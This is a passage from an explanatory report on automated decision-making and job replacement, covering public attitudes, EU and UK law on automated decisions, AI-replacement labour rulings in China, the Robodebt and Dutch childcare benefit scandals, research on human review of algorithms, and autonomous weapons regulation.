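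Chueri and Törnberg conclude that parties disagree mainly about whether governments should speed up AI or govern its direction. Radical-left politicians described AI as a threat to work in about nine in ten of their speeches that gave a clear diagnosis, whereas conservative, liberal and radical-right politicians mostly described it as an opportunity. The control at issue is usually public control over how employers adopt AI, rather than a claimant's right to a human decision. The study selected speeches about work, so it can't show how much members of parliament worry about machines in courts or benefits offices.

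### Whether widespread reactions are evidence

Surveys can show where people object to automation and whether they still object when the machine improves or the question changes. But surveys alone cannot show that the objections are justified, even if everyone surveyed rejects robot judges.

Such reactions may still deserve some weight. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that we should test moral principles against our considered judgements about particular cases, and revise whichever we have less reason to trust. Moral reasoning probably has to start from such judgements, because even the claim that only results matter depends on some of them, such as that suffering is bad. If many people still object to a machine adjudicator after imagining one that outperforms humans, anyone whose moral theory implies that nothing is wrong with it needs to account for that objection.

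A refusal to weigh the benefits of automation can reflect either a principle or a prejudice, and the survey answer looks the same in both cases. Someone who opposes slavery would not reconsider on learning that it was profitable. Similarly, someone who agreed with Brennan-Marquez and Henderson that judges should be open to judgement themselves would reject a machine judge however good it was. The summary of de Mello and colleagues' work does not account for such principled refusals when it treats opponents who would ignore evidence of benefits as feeling rather than thinking.

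History gives the strongest reason for caution about treating people's disapproval as evidence that something is wrong. The economist Alvin Roth pointed out in *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (2007) that people once found it repugnant to charge interest on loans or to insure a life. In 1958 only 4 per cent of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriages between black and white people, compared with 94 per cent in 2021. The disapproval in 1958 reflected American prejudice and was no evidence that such marriages were wrong.

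Reactions to AI might have similarly poor sources. Friis and Riley found that the occupations people want to protect from automation tend to pay more and disproportionately employ white and female workers. If respondents are partly defending the status of those workers, their answers are weaker evidence about what machines should not do. Answers can also depend on how a question is asked. A well-known online experiment suggested that people wanted self-driving cars to spare the young over the old and the rich over the poor. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) found that this apparent preference came from how the experiment posed its dilemmas.

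A reaction deserves more weight if people still have it after getting better information and hearing the question worded differently, and if those affected by the result share it. By this standard, people's aversion to letting a computer decide on surgery is fairly weak evidence, because most chose the computer once they saw that it succeeded more often. Respondents still objected to machine adjudicators when considering a better machine, although they only had to imagine one. Claimants' reluctance deserves particular weight because they know what it is like to depend on the office, though they also have an interest in the outcome.

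The same standard applies when people do not object to automation. Americans' willingness to automate the work of file clerks is weak evidence that the clerks would lose little, since most of the people who gave that answer had never done the job.

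## Do law and human review protect jobs and decisions in different ways?

European law makes much the same distinction as the Americans in Friis and Riley's survey, who opposed automating the adjudicator's job but accepted automating the file clerk's. A person who faces an important automated decision can often insist that a human take part in it. Workers replaced by a machine are usually entitled to notice, consultation and some money, but they can hardly ever require that a human keep doing the work.

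### The right not to be judged by a machine alone

The main rule about decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Kela's automatic refusals rely on the last of these exceptions. When the exception is a contract or consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

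The word "solely" leaves a way round the rule, since a lender can have software score each applicant and an employee turn down the low scorers. The EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score but kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because banks refused the loan in almost every case when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal had counted, SCHUFA could have avoided the rule by saying that the bank decided, and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which binds organisations even if nobody complains.

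Article 14 of the EU's AI Act adds a duty of effective human oversight for high-risk AI, which includes any AI that public authorities use to evaluate who is eligible for essential benefits. *AllotNet* (2026), which quotes these provisions, describes a system for ranking applications for humanitarian aid. The system follows a stricter rule, under which it may queue cases for a person but "may not reject anyone on its own". A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

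Lawmakers have also begun to loosen the rule on automated decisions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate a decision, and clarifying that a contract can justify automation even where a human could have decided. Britain went further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Organisations there may now automate most significant decisions without involving a human beforehand, provided they inform the person and offer a chance to object and to get human intervention afterwards. The general ban now applies only to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

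### What a replaced worker can claim

Redundancy law mostly lets employers decide how many people they need. In Britain, an employer has grounds for redundancy when it needs fewer employees for a particular kind of work, whatever the cause, including automation. The EU's Collective Redundancies Directive of 1998 requires employers planning large numbers of dismissals to consult workers' representatives about avoiding them or softening the effects. A private insurer planning to dismiss 60 of its 200 clerks within a month would have to consult them. The directive exempts public authorities, so clerks in a benefits office would depend on national law. Either way, an employer who has consulted properly can go ahead with the dismissals.

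Chinese courts have recently given workers more protection. A technology company in Hangzhou paid a man surnamed Zhou 25,000 yuan a month to check the output of AI models, until AI took over the checking. The company offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan and dismissed him when he refused. China's Labor Contract Law allows dismissal after a "major change in the objective circumstances" that makes a contract impossible to perform. Xinhua's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* reports that the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court held that replacing Zhou with AI was not such a change, which typically means an event such as a merger or a relocation. The court also thought the pay cut was too large for the new post to be a reasonable offer. An arbitration panel in Beijing had already reached a similar result for a map-data worker. KIOS's *A tech worker in China is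 laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) reports that the panel said the company was making its employee bear the consequences of a technological change it had chosen.

But Zhou wanted more money than the 311,695 yuan his employer had offered, not his old job back. Thubron, in *A Chinese court just ruled companies can't fire workers*, points out that Chinese companies may still restructure around AI if they negotiate, train people and offer reasonable alternatives. The ruling makes replacing a worker more expensive, which may save some jobs, but it doesn't reserve any task for humans. Pak (2026), in *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists*, reported in August that employees were still worried.

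Both bodies of law apply when a machine decides whom to dismiss. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied Article 22 to drivers whose accounts Uber's software had closed on suspicion of fraud, because Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss someone who works through an app. A driver can therefore challenge a dismissal by a machine on the ground that the decision was made in a wrongful way, but has no such complaint if a self-driving car takes over the work.

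### Huq's doubts and the reply to them

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, argues that the special protection for decisions has no sound basis. He focuses on decisions that governments make in large numbers, such as those on bail and welfare. The hardest case for his argument is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who failed to get federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious official looked into it, which seems to show why people need a right to a human decision.

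Huq replies that we should judge the right by all the decisions it would produce. People with weak claims will ask for review too, and those with money and know-how may ask most often. Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose a machine decides 1,000 claims and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer who checks them all, corrects half the errors and wrongly overturns 2 per cent of the 980 good decisions leaves about 30 errors instead of 20. Huq says something similar happened after the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005. Judges gained discretion, and the differences between their sentences almost doubled in some places.

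Huq finds the other grounds for the right no stronger. People may want to take part in a decision for the sake of their dignity, but a few minutes before a powerful stranger who dislikes you can be more humiliating than being judged by a computer. They may want reasons, but officials often give none, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. They may fear that automation concentrates power in the state and large companies, but scattered individuals with a right to review are poorly placed to prevent that, and Huq thinks breaking up those concentrations would be more direct. He would rather give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", from a system with sound data that respects due process, privacy and equality. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), Cary Coglianese agrees, and expects that people may one day demand machine decisions as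 a right.

Huq excludes decisions that have an ethical component and those for which nobody has adequate data. This excludes much of social assistance, where someone has to judge what an applicant needs, so his argument applies mainly to a benefits office's more routine work.

The best reply would hold even if machines made no more mistakes than people. Writing about judges in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas (2024) argues that the law should treat people as able to understand reasons and act on them, so legal reasons must actually produce the ruling. He mentions a program that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. A court that worked like this could be right every time without ever applying the law. The parties should also be able to argue with someone who can weigh their arguments, and someone should answer for the ruling. Huq's defenders can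 say that whoever chose and built the system answers for it, but Tasioulas thinks this is a different kind of responsibility. Designers answer to everyone for how the system works in general, whereas a judge answers to the person affected for the particular decision. He accepts that these points don't rule out machine judges in every context.

An official who signs 200 refusals in an afternoon provides none of this. The reply therefore supports a right to have someone consider the case, not merely sign the decision. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that Article 22 has failed on every count, from accuracy to dignity, and calls for other legal ways to foster human agency. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an individual right to contest decisions, alongside regulation of the systems themselves. That right would have helped Catherine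 Taylor, but it requires the victim to start the process, and two of the worst failures of automated welfare show how hard that can be.

### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, bases many payments on what a person earns each fortnight. The scheme that became known as Robodebt, which began as a pilot in 2015 and expanded in 2016, compared the earnings people had reported with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person could not supply better evidence, the system divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings for every fortnight.

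Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims a benefit of $550 a fortnight for the other half, when she earns nothing. Averaging spreads her $26,000 over the whole year, at $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, the system calculates that she was entitled to only $100 a fortnight while she was out of work. It bills her for the other $450 a fortnight, or $5,850 over 13 fortnights, even though she owes nothing.

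Officials had previously treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, and could ask an employer for pay records. Robodebt left recipients to provide the evidence, and some had to find payslips from years earlier. Reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of that from 381,000 of them.

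Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. The proposal went to cabinet the next year with no mention that it needed new legislation. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed its practice. A compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, told senior managers that the scheme was taking money from people who didn't owe it, but they did not stop it. The government conceded only in November 2019, after a recipient, Deanna Amato, took it to court.

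A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission had heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after Centrelink pursued them for debts. The government refunded what it had collected. It also paid A$112 million to settle a class action, and in 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

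Most of this harm came from policy and from people. A clerk with a pocket calculator could have made the same unlawful claim, and ministers wanted the savings, which they expected to exceed A$1 billion. Automation let the government make such claims on a large scale and made it easy to skip the telephone call to the employer. But the government could have used a machine to find the mismatches and kept officials to investigate them. Even the EU's AI Act might not have covered the scheme, because it is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules people have written, and dividing by 26 is such a rule.

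### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands receive childcare benefit in advance and pay part of the cost themselves. For years, if a family could not prove that it had paid its full share, the tax authority took back the whole year's benefit. A family that had received €10,000 and was €200 short on its own payments could have to repay all of it. Some families lost their homes or went bankrupt.

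Enforcement became harsher after the press reported in 2013 that Bulgarian gangs were fraudulently collecting Dutch benefits. A special team investigated childminding agencies and could stop payments to every family that used a suspect agency. It worked on the assumption that 80 per cent of these families were cheating. Officials also refused payment plans to parents they decided had acted with intent or gross negligence, so small mistakes turned into debts that parents could not repay.

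The tax authority also used a self-learning model to score applications for risk. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor. An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores but received no information about why they had scored so high. The authority has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

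*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), a Dutch parliamentary committee's report, found that the government, parliament and the courts had all breached basic principles of the rule of law. The highest administrative court had upheld the all-or-nothing rule until 2019. As in Australia, an internal lawyer had raised the alarm. The lawyer's 2017 memo advised compensating one group of parents, but managers did not act on it. The data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The government resigned in January 2021.

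The all-or-nothing rule did most to make the debts ruinous, officials' suspicion spread them to innocent people, and the risk model made some of the selection discriminatory. Without the model, the special team would still have stopped payments to whole groups of families, and the rule would still have ruined those who had made small errors. If the rule had not existed, a family that the model singled out would have faced an unfair check and perhaps a bill for €200. Article 22 would have been a weak defence against any of this, because a person looked at the files the model had flagged.

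### Whether reviewers correct the machine

Governments rely heavily on human reviewers. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 41 policies from around the world and found that 20 restrict decisions made by machines alone. Many of these let people request human review after the decision. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight such policies require, and that the promise of oversight then makes flawed systems look safe. He thinks an agency that wants to use an algorithm should first have to produce evidence that people can oversee it effectively.

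In an earlier experiment, *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to predict whether defendants would reoffend or miss court. Participants who saw an algorithm's score predicted better than those who didn't, but worse than the algorithm alone. They were poor at telling when the score was accurate, and it raised their estimates more for black defendants than for white ones. The overrides that Angelova and colleagues studied don't clearly show that experienced judges do better.

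Other reviewers almost always agree with the software. Poland used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get, and job-centre clerks changed its result in 0.58 per cent of cases. A good system would need few corrections, so this low figure doesn't prove that the clerks were careless. But they had little time for each person, and some feared having to justify a change to their supervisors.

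Nevada planned a similar arrangement for contested unemployment claims. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), an AI system would draft each ruling from the hearing transcript and the evidence, and the state hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee would sign the draft or, if they disagreed with it, have to revise it, and the agency would then investigate the discrepancy. Nobody can reread a hearing in five minutes, and only disagreement creates extra work, so a referee with a heavy caseload has a strong incentive to sign. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* notes that Article 22 gives no guidance on judging the quality of a human review.

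Some reviewers do catch mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool scores reports of child neglect and abuse, and the staff who take the calls decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were more likely to depart from the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even where this required a supervisor's approval. The staff had other information about the family, which the people in Green and Chen's experiment lacked.

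In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that members of the Dutch public followed advice more readily when it fitted ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. They did not find this pattern when they repeated the test with 1,345 Dutch civil servants soon after the country's childcare scandal, perhaps because the scandal had made the officials wary of such stereotyping.

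The broadest evidence suggests that the value of review depends on whether people or the AI are better at the task. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. Working together improved results when people were better and worsened them when the AI was. If that holds for public offices, Huq's objection to review as a way of improving accuracy gets stronger as machines improve. The remaining reason for review would be the kind of answerability that Tasioulas describes, which takes time and so uses up some of the labour that automation was supposed to save.

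### Weapons that choose their targets

Armies have long used machines to spare soldiers dangerous work, and hardly anyone objects to a robot that defuses bombs. A remotely piloted drone keeps its crew out of danger, but the crew still decides whether to fire. Laying a landmine, by contrast, may require a soldier to risk death, but no one decides to kill the particular person who later steps on it and dies. Most countries have banned anti-personnel mines under a 1997 treaty. An autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, can keep soldiers out of danger and also take over the decision to attack.

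Supporters of autonomous weapons mostly argue that they could save lives. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that robots might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they need not shoot out of fear or revenge. Opponents answer that an attacker has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive for the military gain, and they want a person to make that kind of judgement and answer for it. The possibility that nobody could fairly be blamed for a massacre adds to their case.

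A separate objection to replacing soldiers' labour is that a government may go to war more readily if it risks none of its own soldiers. This objection applies to piloted drones too. Even Huq accepts that there could be an obligation to keep a person involved in drone strikes if doing so restrained their use without seriously harming the war effort.

Human approval of military strikes can be as cursory as in a benefits office. The Israeli magazine *+972* reported in 2024 that officers using Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike. The Israeli army denied relying on the system in this way and said that analysts checked every target independently.

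On 21 November 2026, after more than a decade of talks, the 128 states in the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to draw up an international instrument on autonomous weapons within two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will write it and recommend whether it should be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to limit the rest. Those rules would still let armies automate much dangerous work.

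The agreement is weaker than most governments wanted. A month earlier, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for treaty negotiations. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) lists the United States, Russia and Israel among those that opposed binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate", according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block the experts' proposals.
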